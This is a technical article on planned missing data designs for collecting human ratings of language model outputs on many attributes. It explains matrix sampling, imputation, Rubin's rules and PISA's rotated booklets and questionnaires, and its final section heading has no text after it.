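# Planned missing data designs for collecting human feedback on many attributes

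## Why raters are asked about fewer attributes, and what planned missing data means

In a planned missing data design, the researcher decides in advance, usually at random, which values not to collect. School testing programmes and population surveys use such designs to keep tests and interviews short. Each person answers part of a long questionnaire, and statisticians estimate the overall results from these partial answers. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem when they pay people to rate a language model's writing on qualities such as accuracy or harmlessness, because long rating forms take time and tire the raters. Developers use the ratings to compare systems and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an output.

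The made-up table below shows the survey method applied to ratings. A chatbot wrote six answers, and one person rated each answer from 1 to 5 on two of four attributes (the qualities being rated). A dash marks a rating the developer chose not to collect.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Politeness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Answer 2 | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| Answer 3 | 5 | – | – | 5 |
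| Answer 4 | – | 4 | 3 | – |
| Answer 5 | – | 2 | – | 5 |
| Answer 6 | – | – | 5 | 4 |

Each answer is an item, the thing people rate. A full table would take 6 × 4 = 24 ratings, and this one took 12. With three raters per answer, a full table would take 72. In general, the full count is items × attributes × raters.

That product gets large quickly. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of 21,362 model responses with five attributes and three raters kept per response, which makes 320,430 ratings. That total excludes about half of all the annotations, which the team and its vendor threw out. A sixth attribute would have added another 64,086 ratings. Expert evaluations can have much longer forms. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical specialists judged chat consultations on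 32 general attributes and 9 more about the handling of photos and documents.

The three usual ways to reduce the number of ratings are to drop attributes, rate fewer items, and ask each rater about only a subset of the attributes.

Dropping an attribute loses little if another one carries nearly the same information. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so helpfulness could probably stand in for it. That correlation may be partly due to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the separate scores, because the same person gave both scores in one sitting. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06, so helpfulness ratings can't replace it, however many are collected. Having more attributes can also be useful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends that developers split annotation into separable dimensions, partly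 because different dimensions call for different annotators, such as experts for factual questions and a representative group for questions about what the public should have to tolerate.

Rating fewer items reduces both reading and rating, but it narrows the range of outputs that raters see. Wang and colleagues did something similar, showing raters two responses per prompt instead of the four in an earlier dataset to limit the mental load. As *HelpSteer* (2023) explains for that earlier dataset, the work grows linearly with the number of responses per prompt when raters score each response, but quadratically when they compare pairs. For each attribute, four responses need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and eight need 8 ratings or 28 comparisons.

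### From survey questions to attributes

Asking each person only a subset of the questions has long been common outside AI, where it is called matrix sampling. Gonzalez and Eltinge, in *Multiple Matrix Sampling*, trace it to educational testing in the early 1950s and review it as a way to shorten a US household spending interview that takes about 65 minutes. One reason they give is that long questionnaires lower the quality of the answers as well as the response rate. Respondents who lose motivation may start giving the same answer to every question with a similar scale.

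Raters probably do this too, although the evidence in that review comes from surveys. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue more broadly that sixty years of behavioural research apply to annotation, including the finding that people routinely answer questions they have no opinion on. If they are right, a full table may hold less information than it appears to, so leaving some cells empty on purpose loses less.

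A survey table has one row per respondent and one column per question. In a table of human feedback, each column is an attribute and each row is a rating occasion, which is one rater judging one item once. Each occasion needs its own row because a rater may judge hundreds of items and see a different subset of attributes each time. Attributes that the developer always assigns together make up a block, and the set of blocks shown on one occasion is a form.

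Rating items differs from answering a survey in two ways. Survey respondents mostly report on themselves, and nobody else can answer for them. Raters judge something else, so several can judge the same item, and one can supply a rating for an attribute that another was not asked about. But every rating reflects both the quality of the item and the habits of the rater, such as a stable tendency to score low (rater severity).

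The rater must also read the item first, and a shorter form does not shorten the reading. If an answer takes three minutes to read and each rating takes 15 seconds, a form with six attributes takes 4.5 minutes and a form with three takes 3.75, so halving the ratings saves a sixth of the time. In a survey, where answering questions takes nearly all of the time, halving the questions saves close to half. When items are long, short forms save little time, so the main argument for them has to be better ratings.

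### Three reasons for an empty cell

How an analyst can use an incomplete table depends on why its cells are empty. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification of these reasons in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of an online textbook on imputation, and *Introduction to Missing Data* (Enders, 2022) both explain it. Let M = 1 when a rating is missing.

Ratings are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any value, seen or unseen:

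Pr(M = 1 | seen, unseen) = Pr(M = 1)

A computer that draws two of the four attributes by lottery for each rating occasion produces gaps of this sort.

Ratings are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on values that the analyst has:

Pr(M = 1 | seen, unseen) = Pr(M = 1 | seen)

Suppose every rater scores accuracy, and the form then asks about harmlessness 80% of the time if the accuracy score was 1 or 2, but only 20% of the time otherwise. The raw average of the harmlessness scores will over-represent inaccurate answers. But among answers with the same accuracy score, chance alone determines which harmlessness scores are missing, so an analysis that takes accuracy into account can correct the average. Such data are called "missing at random", a term that Enders says confuses people because it sounds haphazard but describes something systematic.

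Ratings are missing not at random when the chance that a rating is missing depends on its unseen value, even after accounting for all the observed data. For example, a rater who finds an answer slightly offensive might skip the harmlessness question to avoid giving a low score, and the analyst can't tell from the observed data that this is why the rating is missing.

Random assignment satisfies the "completely at random" condition because the draw takes place before anyone has read the item, so it cannot depend on the scores. This is why Enders can write that planned designs "cannot introduce bias". That guarantee covers only bias from the missing scores, and it assumes that a rater would have given the same clarity score whichever other attributes were on the form. If the other attributes change the score (a context effect), short-form ratings can differ from long-form ones even though the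 assignment was random.

When raters choose which attributes to skip, the gaps may depend on the item, since they have already read it. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients rated their consultations with AMIE, a medical system from Google, and with primary care physicians on 26 qualities. The comparison on "Acknowledging Mistakes" uses only 41 ratings, and the one on respecting privacy uses 108. Presumably many consultations contained no mistake that the actor could see. In such cases there is no missing rating to estimate, and filling the gap statistically would invent one. It is therefore useful to record whether the design, the rater or the item caused each gap.

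Sometimes skipping is too rare to matter. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three annotators rated 300 questionnaire statements on six attributes. They left 14 of the 5,400 ratings blank, including six from one annotator who skipped an entire statement. The analysis averages the available ratings, which is unlikely to do any harm when only about 0.26% are missing.

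### Attributes that never appear together

Choosing the attributes by lottery keeps the missing scores from biasing the averages. To estimate the relation between two attributes, the analyst also needs occasions on which raters score both. The share of rating occasions that meet this condition is the pair's joint coverage. In the table above, each attribute has scores on three of the six occasions, and each of the six possible pairs occurs once, so every pair has a joint coverage of one sixth. One occasion is too few to estimate a correlation, but 600 occasions in the same pattern would give each pair 100.

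Now suppose the developer puts accuracy and clarity in one block, politeness and harmlessness in another, and assigns one block to each answer. This still gives 12 ratings, three for each attribute. But no answer is now rated on both accuracy and politeness, so the ratings contain no direct information about whether the two rise and fall together, and collecting more answers on the same forms would not provide any.

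A linking attribute helps less than one might hope. Suppose that some occasions pair accuracy with clarity and others pair clarity with politeness, and that both correlations come out at 0.6. The correlation between accuracy and politeness could then be anything in the range

0.6 × 0.6 ± (1 − 0.6²) = 0.36 ± 0.64

or from −0.28 to 1.00. To get a single number the analyst must add an assumption about the association that remains once clarity is held fixed. The usual one is conditional independence: clarity accounts for everything that accuracy and politeness share, which gives exactly 0.36. The textbook section *Other applications* describes this assumption for the related problem of merging two surveys of different people, and suggests adding a third file of records that carry outside information when the assumption is doubtful. For ratings, such a file could be a modest number of occasions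 on which raters see all the attributes.

Unlike surveys of people about themselves, human feedback lets different raters score the same answer. If one rater scores an answer's accuracy and another scores its politeness, data from many answers show whether accurate answers tend to be polite. However, the data do not show how strongly the two scores are correlated within one rater's judgement of an answer, and that correlation includes any halo effect.

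### Filling the gaps, or working around them

Many split surveys rely on multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times. The analyst first fits a statistical model to the observed ratings to estimate how the attributes relate. The model gives a range of plausible values for each empty cell, and the analyst draws one at random. Repeating this m times gives m completed tables that differ only in the imputed ratings. The analyst computes the quantity of interest in each table, such as a system's mean clarity score, and averages the m results.

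The uncertainty of that average follows from a formula known as Rubin's rules, which *Why and when multiple imputation works* derives in full:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance. W is the sampling variance, averaged over the completed tables. It would exist even if no ratings were missing, because the developer has only a sample of answers. B is the variance of the m results around their own average, and it reflects uncertainty about the missing ratings. The B/m term is added because m is finite.

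Take five imputations with means of 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.5, and let W be 0.010. The overall mean is 3.5. The deviations from it are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 0.02, and dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 0.005. Then

T = 0.010 + 1.2 × 0.005 = 0.016

and the standard error is √0.016, about 0.126. The share of the variance that comes from the missing ratings is 0.006/0.016, or 37.5%, which is fairly high. More imputations would trim only the B/m part: with 50 of them and the same B, T would be 0.0151. Analysts traditionally used three to ten, and the textbook now advises more, for example 50.

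Filling each gap once, with the model's best guess, leaves the uncertainty in B out of the calculation. In the example, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.100 or less instead of the correct 0.126. It also distorts associations, because the guesses lie exactly on the prediction line, while real ratings scatter around it. Enders simulated 1,000 samples of 100 people with two variables whose true correlation was −0.40, and deleted half the values of one variable at random. The correlation averaged −0.52 after best-guess filling and −0.28 after filling with the mean. *Ad-hoc solutions* calls best-guess filling probably the most dangerous of the simple methods and extends the warning to its machine-learning versions, so the warning is relevant whenever a model's predicted ratings go into a table next to human ones.

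In maximum likelihood, the analyst specifies a model for the ratings, for example a mean for each attribute and a correlation for each pair, and finds the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable, without filling in the missing ones. Each rating occasion contributes whatever scores it has. In Enders's simulation this recovered the −0.40. *What the book does not cover* presents multiple imputation as an extension of the same approach, with an added step that produces completed tables people can inspect and makes standard errors easier to obtain for a wider range of quantities. Given the same model and enough imputations, the two methods should mostly agree. Neither can provide a correlation for attributes that are never rated together unless the model assumes one. They also don't correct for missingness that depends on the unseen score. When Enders made deletion depend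 on the missing value itself, maximum likelihood was off too, at −0.36.

### What the ratings are for

How much of this a developer needs depends on what the ratings are for, and a design that is good for one purpose can be poor for another.

If the aim is an average score for a system on each attribute, random gaps are easy to live with. The mean of the observed ratings is unbiased, joint coverage can be zero, and Gonzalez and Eltinge note that averages need nothing beyond the cases at hand. The best use of a fixed number of rating occasions is to spread them over as many items as possible. If answers differ in quality with variance 1 and raters' scores scatter around an answer's quality with variance 1, then 300 ratings of 300 different answers give the mean a variance of (1 + 1)/300 = 0.0067. Three ratings each of 100 answers give 1/100 + 1/300 = 0.0133, twice as much. (This treats the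 raters' errors as independent, which a few very severe raters would upset.)

Developers need joint coverage for every pair of attributes whose association they want to estimate. For example, a developer who wants to know whether politer answers are less accurate has to put politeness and accuracy on enough of the same forms, or at least have raters score both on the same items.

The most demanding aim is to estimate a score for each individual item, which is what datasets for training reward models need. Multiple imputation is instead designed to estimate quantities that describe a whole population, and it deliberately produces several different values for each missing rating. How well a single missing rating can be predicted depends on how strongly the attributes correlate. In the HelpSteer2 figures, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so a linear prediction of correctness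 from helpfulness would be off by about a third of a standard deviation on average (√(1 − 0.94²) = 0.34). Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.50, so the same kind of prediction would be off by 0.87 standard deviations, which is barely better than giving every response the same score.

So Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate every response, added two more when the three disagreed strongly about helpfulness, and kept the three scores that agreed best. A developer with this aim can still shorten the forms by asking each rater of an item about only some of the attributes. If three raters each score four of six attributes, every attribute can get two ratings on every item. Whether two ratings are enough depends on the attribute, because raters agree more on some than on others. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence,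 where 1 is perfect agreement.

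## PISA: rotating test booklets and questionnaires among students

Matrix sampling began in school testing because the people who commission a test often want to know about a school system rather than individual pupils. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the US Educational Testing Service, worked out how to estimate a group's scores on a whole test when each pupil answers only part of it. David Shoemaker published a handbook of matrix sampling designs and formulas in 1973.

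The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of pupils since 1969, at first gave each pupil only one of several separate packages of questions, so analysts could not correlate answers across packages. In 1984 NAEP moved to overlapping booklets, so that for any two blocks of questions on the same subject, some pupils answered both.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) uses the same approach. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run PISA since 2000. The programme tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, then asks them about their homes, schools and attitudes. Rotating the test has worked well from the start, but rotating the questionnaire has been much more contentious, and PISA has twice adopted it and then dropped it.

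### Thirteen booklets in 2006

PISA 2006 had 184 test questions: 108 in science, 48 in mathematics and 28 in reading. Together they made up six and a half hours of testing, but each student was tested for only two hours. The designers sorted the questions into 13 half-hour clusters (called blocks here) and put four clusters in each of 13 booklets. Each cluster appeared once in each of the four booklet positions and shared one booklet with each other cluster.

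One layout with these properties numbers the clusters 1 to 13 and puts clusters 1, 2, 4 and 10 in the first booklet. Each later booklet's cluster numbers are one higher than those in the booklet before it, going back to 1 after 13.

| Booklet | 1st half-hour | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
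| 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

This works because the gaps between the four starting numbers, counted both ways around a circle of 13, are the numbers from 1 to 12, each exactly once. Thirteen clusters make 78 pairs, and 13 booklets with six pairs each hold 78, so no pair can repeat if all are covered. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. In general, if there are v blocks, each form holds k of them, each block appears on r forms and each pair appears together on λ forms, then r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1). Here that is 4 × 3 = 1 × 12. Most combinations of numbers don't fit the equation, and designers then accept a design in which pairs appear together nearly equally often.

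Balancing the positions protects against fatigue. Students do worse late in a test, so a cluster that always came last would look harder than it is. With every cluster in every position equally often, the loss falls on all of them alike. (It is still there, and it still lowers the scores.)

Because the pairs are balanced, 1/13 of the students receive any given pair of clusters. In the US sample of 5,611, that is about 430 students per pair and 1,730 per cluster. Balancing also ensures that no cluster always appears with the same others, which matters if working on one cluster changes how students do on another. This protection is only partial, because each pair appears together in just one booklet and so always in the same order. In the table, for example, cluster 1 always comes before cluster 2. A developer worried that rating one attribute might affect the rating of the next could add 13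 more forms with the same blocks in reverse order.

### From answers to plausible values

Students with different booklets answer different questions, so their percentages of correct answers are not comparable. PISA deals with this by combining two statistical models.

The item response model (the "item" in its name is a test question) gives the chance that a student answers a question correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, it is

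P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the student's proficiency and δ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If the student is one unit above the question, it is 73%, and one unit below, 27%. PISA 2006 used a more general version that also covers partly correct answers and several subjects at once. The model can take whatever questions a student happened to get. Answers to easy and hard booklets end up on one scale because δ accounts for the difference, and the gaps do no harm because the design created them.

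The population model describes how proficiency varies among students:

θ = γ₀ + γ₁w₁ + γ₂w₂ + … + e

The w's are facts about the student (such as gender or parents' education), the γ's are their weights, and e is a normally distributed residual.

The software estimates the γ's and the variance of e from the test answers, without computing a score for any student. For any trial values, it computes how probable a student's answers are at each level of proficiency, and averages these probabilities using the population model's weight for each level. It then adjusts the values until the answers of the whole sample are as probable as possible.

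Few researchers can run such software, so PISA also publishes plausible values, which are multiple imputations that treat each student's proficiency as missing data. The two models together give a range of likely proficiencies for each student, and PISA 2006 drew five values at random from that range for each scale.

Random draws may seem an odd thing to publish when a best estimate is available. Suppose that true proficiency has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and that the test measures each student with an error whose standard deviation is 50. Take a student whose answers alone point to 600. There are more students below 600 than above it, so this is more likely to be a slightly weaker student who had a good day. The best estimate is 580, with a standard deviation of about 45 around it. Across all students, the choice of what to publish has these effects:

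| Published value | Standard deviation | Share above 700 |
|---|---|---|
| (True proficiency) | 100 | 2.3% |
| Estimate from the answers alone | 112 | 3.7% |
| Best estimate | 89 | 1.3% |
| Plausible value | 100 | 2.3% |

The estimates from the answers alone spread too widely because they include measurement error. The best estimates cluster too closely around the middle. Only the plausible values have the right spread, so they give the right share of top students.

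Plausible values are useless as scores for an individual student. A student's five values might be 520, 560, 585, 610 and 640, in random order. *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study Update* (Burg, 2024) describes a video for US students in the 2025 round, which explains that they will not get individual scores because nobody takes the whole assessment.

The same example shows why the population model has to include the students' backgrounds. Suppose girls average 40 points more than boys, and the model leaves gender out. It pulls every student a fifth of the way towards the common mean of 500, so the gap in the plausible values shrinks to 32 points. If the model includes gender, it pulls girls towards the girls' mean and boys towards the boys' mean, and the gap stays at 40. The w's should therefore include every variable that researchers may later want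 to relate to proficiency.

### Why rotating the questionnaire was harder

The w's come mostly from the student questionnaire, which until 2012 was the same 30 minutes of questions for every student. There were good reasons to ask more questions. More things might explain performance as PISA covers more subjects, and in most countries scores differ more between students than between schools, so the explanation has to come largely from what students report.

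Unlike the item response model, the population model cannot skip a missing value, because the sum γ₁w₁ + γ₂w₂ + … has no value for a student who never got the question behind w₂. When a student occasionally skipped a question, PISA put the country's average in place of the missing number and added a yes/no variable marking the gap. It then condensed all the questionnaire variables into as many components as it took to keep 95% of their variance. Rotation would make such gaps common, because a third or half of the students would lack a given rotated variable by design.

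A simulation published in 2013 tested how much this would matter. It took PISA 2006 data from nine countries, including Colombia and Hong Kong, deleted the answers that a rotated questionnaire would not have collected, and recomputed the plausible values. It kept the main background variables for all students: age, gender, grade, parents' education and occupation, migration, home language and possessions. It split the remaining variables into two sets, keeping one set for half of the students and the other set for the other half.

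The researchers allocated the variables in two ways. In the even allocation, both sets correlated about equally with science performance. In the uneven one, they put the strong predictors in one set and the weak ones in the other.

They also tried three ways of feeding the resulting data to the population model. The first used only the common part. The second used everything jointly, with averages and gap markers in place of the missing half. The third fitted a separate model to each half of the students. They did not try multiple imputation, because five completed datasets would have meant five times the operational work.

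Average scores hardly changed. Countries' means in mathematics ranged from 370 to 547, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, and no mean in any subject changed by close to that much. The standard deviations were less stable. Their changes exceeded the largest standard error among the countries twice in mathematics, seven times in science and 19 times in reading. In mathematics and science, all of these larger changes came from the uneven allocation. In reading, combining uneven allocation with separate models produced one in every country, while using only the common part never did.

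The estimates changed most in the tails of the distribution. In Colombia, the reading score that marks off the bottom 5% of students shifted by 17 points with the uneven allocation and separate models. The researchers called this immaterial because the standard errors for such estimates in Colombia ranged from 5 to 11 points. But they had planned to treat any difference larger than its standard error as substantive, and the 17-point shift exceeds even the largest of those errors.

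They then compared 3,480 correlations between background variables and proficiency with their original values. Between 82 and 110 of them, or 2% to 3%, changed by more than 0.03 (the published counts disagree). The uneven allocation accounted for 76 of these. Almost all the large changes weakened the correlation, as one would expect when the population model has less information.

So if a developer has to split predictors between forms, each form should get a fair share of the useful ones. The finding that rotation did little damage applies less well to chatbot ratings. It held in PISA largely because two hours of testing had already measured each student's proficiency quite precisely, so the questionnaire had little to add, whereas a chatbot's answer may have only two or three ratings per attribute. In the example with girls and boys, raising the measurement error from 50 points to 100 would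 shrink the 40-point gap to 20 if the model left gender out.

The simulation also could not estimate correlations between two background variables on different forms, because no student had answered both. The researchers mentioned a three-form layout that would solve this, but did not pursue it because it saves less time.

### Three questionnaires in 2012, and the objections

PISA 2012 used the three-form layout. Every student got a common part and two of three rotating blocks: A and B, A and C, or B and C. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Context Questionnaire Framework*, this fitted 41 minutes of material into 30 minutes per student. If the blocks were equally long, the common part took about 8 minutes and each block 11 minutes. Every pair of variables now had direct data, from a third of the students if the two variables were in different rotating blocks and from two thirds if they were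 in the same block.

PISA uses several questions to measure each construct, such as perseverance or a sense of belonging, because no single question captures it. The 2012 design kept all the questions on a construct in the same block, so a student answered either all the questions on perseverance or none of them.

The OECD cites several studies that found very small or negligible effects on the measurement of proficiency. It also cites two concerns raised by the psychometrician Matthias von Davier: that plausible values might be biased, and that researchers lose students when they put many variables into one regression. If a regression uses one variable from block A and one from block B, a third of the students have complete data. If it uses one from each of the three blocks, no student does, so dropping incomplete cases, as statistical software usually does by default, leaves an empty dataset.

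David Kaplan and Dan Su tested the alternative, imputing the missing answers, in 2016. Imputation reproduced the distribution of proficiency well, but it biased the correlations between background variables and proficiency. They suspected that this happened because the imputation model did not include the plausible values for proficiency. A model that leaves out proficiency fills in answers too weakly related to it.

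A follow-up in 2018 put preliminary plausible values into the imputation model and compared three layouts on the US data from 2006. All students kept 15 background scales, and the other 19 scales rotated among forms. The first layout had two forms, as in the earlier simulation, and the second had three, as in PISA 2012. The third had 19 forms with about half of the rotating scales on each, arranged so that every pair of scales appeared together on three, four or five forms. The table gives the results with multiple imputation. "Small bias" means that a regression coefficient was within 0.08 standard deviations of its value in the complete data. The last column gives the share of coefficients whose sampling variance at least doubled.

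| Layout | Missing values in rotating scales | Joint coverage of a pair | Small bias | Variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forms | 50% | 0% or 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Three forms | 33% | 33% or 67% | 100% | 10% |
| Nineteen forms | 50% | 16% to 26% | 100% | 47% |

The three-form layout did best, but it also had the least missing data, so comparing it with the others is not quite fair. The two-form and 19-form layouts had the same amount of missing data and differed only in whether every pair of scales appeared together on at least one form. Precision was about equally poor in both. Bias was smaller with 19 forms, both in the regressions and in the correlations among the background scales. With two forms, the imputation had no direct data on how scales on different forms relate.

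The layout also affected bias more than the number of imputations (one or five) did. As expected, imputing once understated the standard errors. For average proficiency, they were even smaller than in the complete data.

In 2015 PISA went back to giving every student the same questionnaire, and it did so again in 2018. It lengthened the questionnaire from 30 to 35 minutes. The OECD describes this as a compromise that gave researchers a dataset without planned gaps while still letting PISA include more variables than would fit in 30 minutes. Given the simulation evidence, the decision probably had as much to do with convenience for the many people who use the data as with concern about bias.

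### Five questions per construct in 2022

PISA 2022 rotated the questions within each construct. If there were ten statements about perseverance, each student responded to five, chosen at random by the computer. The plan in the framework was for pools of 8 to 10 questions per construct, while OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* gives a range of 6 to 12. The selection depended on both a random number for the student and the screen's position in the questionnaire, so that a student would not get questions from the same positions, such as first, second, fourth, fifth and seventh, on every screen.

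When each student answers five of the ten questions on a construct, each question gets answers from half of the students. The probability that a student answers both of two given questions on the same construct is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 22%. For two questions on different constructs, it is 25% if the draws are independent. Every pair of questions therefore has some students who answered both. Every student also has a score on every construct, so the design doesn't exclude anyone from a regression on ten constructs.

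Like the test scores, these questionnaire scores depend on an item response model, because people agree with some statements more readily than with others. A student who drew the five statements that are easiest to agree with would have too high a raw average. The scores are also less precise because each uses fewer questions. If ten questions give a reliability of 0.90 (the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error), five comparable questions give 0.82, by the standard formula for shortening a test. Rotating whole constructs would have given good measurements of some constructs for each student, but PISA chose rougher measurements of all of them.

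A fixed scale with the same five questions for everyone would take students just as long. Jonas Bertling and Jonathan Weeks compared the options in simulations with data from 2012 and 2015 and presented the results to PISA's technical advisers. Random draws did best among the rotating designs. They also gave better comparisons with earlier rounds than a shortened fixed scale, presumably because all the old questions stayed in use.

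PISA did not rotate every question. Every student received questions that stand alone, such as the number of mathematics lessons per week, because no other question could replace them. Every student also received the questions behind PISA's index of socio-economic status. OECD gives comparability with earlier rounds as the reason, but it also distinguishes more generally between traits like perseverance, which many interchangeable questions can measure, and indices like socio-economic status. Researchers construct that index from parts such as parents' education and occupation, so leaving out a part changes what it means.

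Questions could not be drawn at random on paper, which four countries still used, so their students got every question in a smaller pool. The OECD explains that the computer version of the main survey kept the random draw only for constructs whose scales had worked well in a field trial.

### Back to a fixed form in 2025

The latest round, with 91 countries and economies according to OECD's *Reader's guide*, did not keep the method. PISA tried it again in the 2024 field trial and expected to use it in the main study, but after seeing the results chose a fixed questionnaire for all students. Burg, who reported the change for the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), writes that this required cutting a large number of questions internationally. (The memo is dated January 2024 but refers to events of June 2024, so it is probably from January 2025.) The final US version, NCES's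 *PISA 2025 Questionnaire* (2023), fits this account, since the entry for within-construct sampling in its notes on individual questions is either "No" or blank.

Burg attributes the decision to an empirical evaluation of the field trial and gives no details. The reason could have been a statistical problem, a practical problem or a preference for simpler data. The reversal is some evidence against the method, since PISA had already used it in a full round and had new data on how it performed, but it is not strong evidence without the reasons.

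### Splitting within attributes

In human feedback, an attribute takes the place of a construct. Suppose a developer measures four attributes with six questions each. The questions on clarity, for example, might ask about the order of the points, the length of the sentences and unexplained terms. A rater who answers two questions on each attribute answers eight instead of 24, and every rating occasion yields a rough score on all four attributes. If each rater instead answered all six questions on two of the attributes, they would answer 12 questions, and any given pair of attributes would be rated together on only a sixth of the occasions.

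Most rating forms, like HelpSteer2's, have one question per attribute, so an attribute's questions can't be split across forms. A developer with such a form has to rotate whole attributes, as PISA did in 2012, and should ensure that every pair of attributes appears together on at least one form. The developer could instead write several questions per attribute, but this helps only if the questions can substitute for one another.

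Developers have one advantage over PISA because they already know, for every item, the variables that a population model for chatbot answers needs most, without asking raters. These include which system wrote the answer, the type of prompt and the answer's length. The model should include these variables, because with few ratings per item it would otherwise shrink the differences between systems considerably. The resulting plausible values would be suitable for comparing systems but not for training a reward model.

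If every form includes every attribute, the rater still has to think about all of them each time, so shortening the form this way may do little to reduce the halo effect. This drawback matters less in PISA. Rotating whole attributes at least lets a rater concentrate on a few.

Questions about harmlessness are also poorly suited to splitting among raters. Harmlessness resembles socio-economic status more than perseverance because it has distinct parts. A response can be polite, unbiased and respectful of privacy and still contain dangerous medical advice. If a rater isn't asked about medical advice, their other answers give little hint of the problem. A developer could split the questions on clarity and still ask every rater all the questions on harm.

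## The three-form design and the precision it buys

PISA's 2012 questionnaire gave each student a common part and two of three rotating blocks, a layout psychologists call the three-form design. Researchers were already using it in the late 1980s, and John Graham and colleagues described it formally in papers published in 1994 and 1996. *Planned missing data designs in psychological research* (Graham, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to collect data on 33% more questions than any one person answers.

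To use the three-form design for ratings, a developer divides the attributes into a common block X and three partial blocks A, B and C, then randomly assigns one of three forms to each rating occasion: XAB, XAC or XBC. If the blocks are equal in size, each form contains three quarters of the attributes. Forms with nine attributes each can therefore cover 12 in total, which is 33% more than a single form contains.

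The table shows how often raters score each attribute and each pair of attributes, first as a share and then for 1,200 rating occasions.

| What raters score | Share of occasions | Out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute in X | all | 1,200 |
| An attribute in A, B or C | 2/3 | 800 |
| Two attributes in X | all | 1,200 |
| One attribute in X and one in A | 2/3 | 800 |
| Two attributes in A | 2/3 | 800 |
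| One attribute in A and one in B | 1/3 | 400 |

### Averages at equal effort

Ratings cost money, so a developer who skips some can spend the savings on others. Planned gaps would throw data away if raters would score all 12 attributes on the same 1,200 occasions for the same pay. In *Planned missing data designs and methods*, Noble and Nakagawa (2021) recommend designs with planned gaps to ecologists, but expect resistance because researchers have learned to treat missing data as a nuisance.

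A fair comparison therefore holds the raters' effort fixed. *On the Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Planned Missingness Designs* (Rhemtulla, Savalei and Little, 2016) does this by comparing each planned missing design with a smaller complete sample that has the same number of answers. With 12 attributes, 10,800 ratings cover 900 occasions with the full form (900 × 12) or 1,200 with a three-form design (1,200 × 9).

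Suppose raters score an attribute in block A on n of N occasions. Its ratings have variance σ², and the attributes in X, which raters score every time, predict a share R² of that variance. The variance of the attribute's estimated mean is then approximately

(σ²/n)[1 − R²(1 − n/N)]

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance of a plain average of n ratings. The bracket is the factor by which knowing X reduces that variance. In it, 1 − n/N is the share of occasions without a rating, and R² measures how well X predicts the missing ratings. If R² is 0, the bracket equals 1 and X doesn't help. If R² is 1, the expression becomes σ²/N, the variance we would get if raters had scored the attribute every time.

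The formula above adds the variance from two parts of each rating, the part that X predicts and the remainder. The analyst knows the predictable part on all N occasions, so it contributes R²σ²/N. The remainder is available on only n occasions, so it contributes (1 − R²)σ²/n. To use X, the analyst checks whether the items that raters scored on A had unusually high or low scores on X, and corrects the average for A to match. Maximum likelihood and multiple imputation both make this correction automatically.

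In the example, n is 800 and N is 1,200. If R is 0.6, the bracket is 1 − 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.88. The effective sample size, which is the number of fully observed ratings that would give the same precision, is 800/0.88 = 909. The full form gives 900, so the designs are practically equal. They break even when

800/(1 − R²/3) = 900

which gives R² = 1/3, or R of about 0.58. At R = 0.3 the effective sample size is 825, and at R = 0.8 it is 1,017. Even an attribute that X can't predict at all keeps 800 ratings, and its standard error is only 6% larger than with the full form. Attributes in X have 1,200 ratings each, whatever the correlations.

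As a rough guide, if helpfulness were the only predictor in X, HelpSteer2's correlations would give effective sample sizes of 1,134 for correctness (r = 0.94), 873 for coherence (r = 0.50) and 801 for verbosity (r = 0.06). Any halo effect in these correlations makes missing ratings easier to predict, but only because the ratings it influences carry less separate information.

The formula slightly understates this design's precision because it uses only X. Raters who skip A fill out form XBC, so the analyst can also use their scores on B and C. When Rhemtulla and colleagues added an X block to a design that already had A, B and C, the averages in the partial blocks became only about 1% more precise.

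Two designs that collect the same number of ratings can take different amounts of effort. If raters spend most of their time reading, a shorter form saves little time, and the break-even point rises. Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that if an occasion costs the same however long the form is, reducing fatigue is the only reason left for planned gaps. But they also calculate a case where the full form is so long that it takes a second session, which doubles the cost. An estimate from the design with planned gaps then has 70% of the precision of complete data, compared with 75% for the smaller complete sample, but is 40% more precise per dollar than that sample.

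### Associations between blocks

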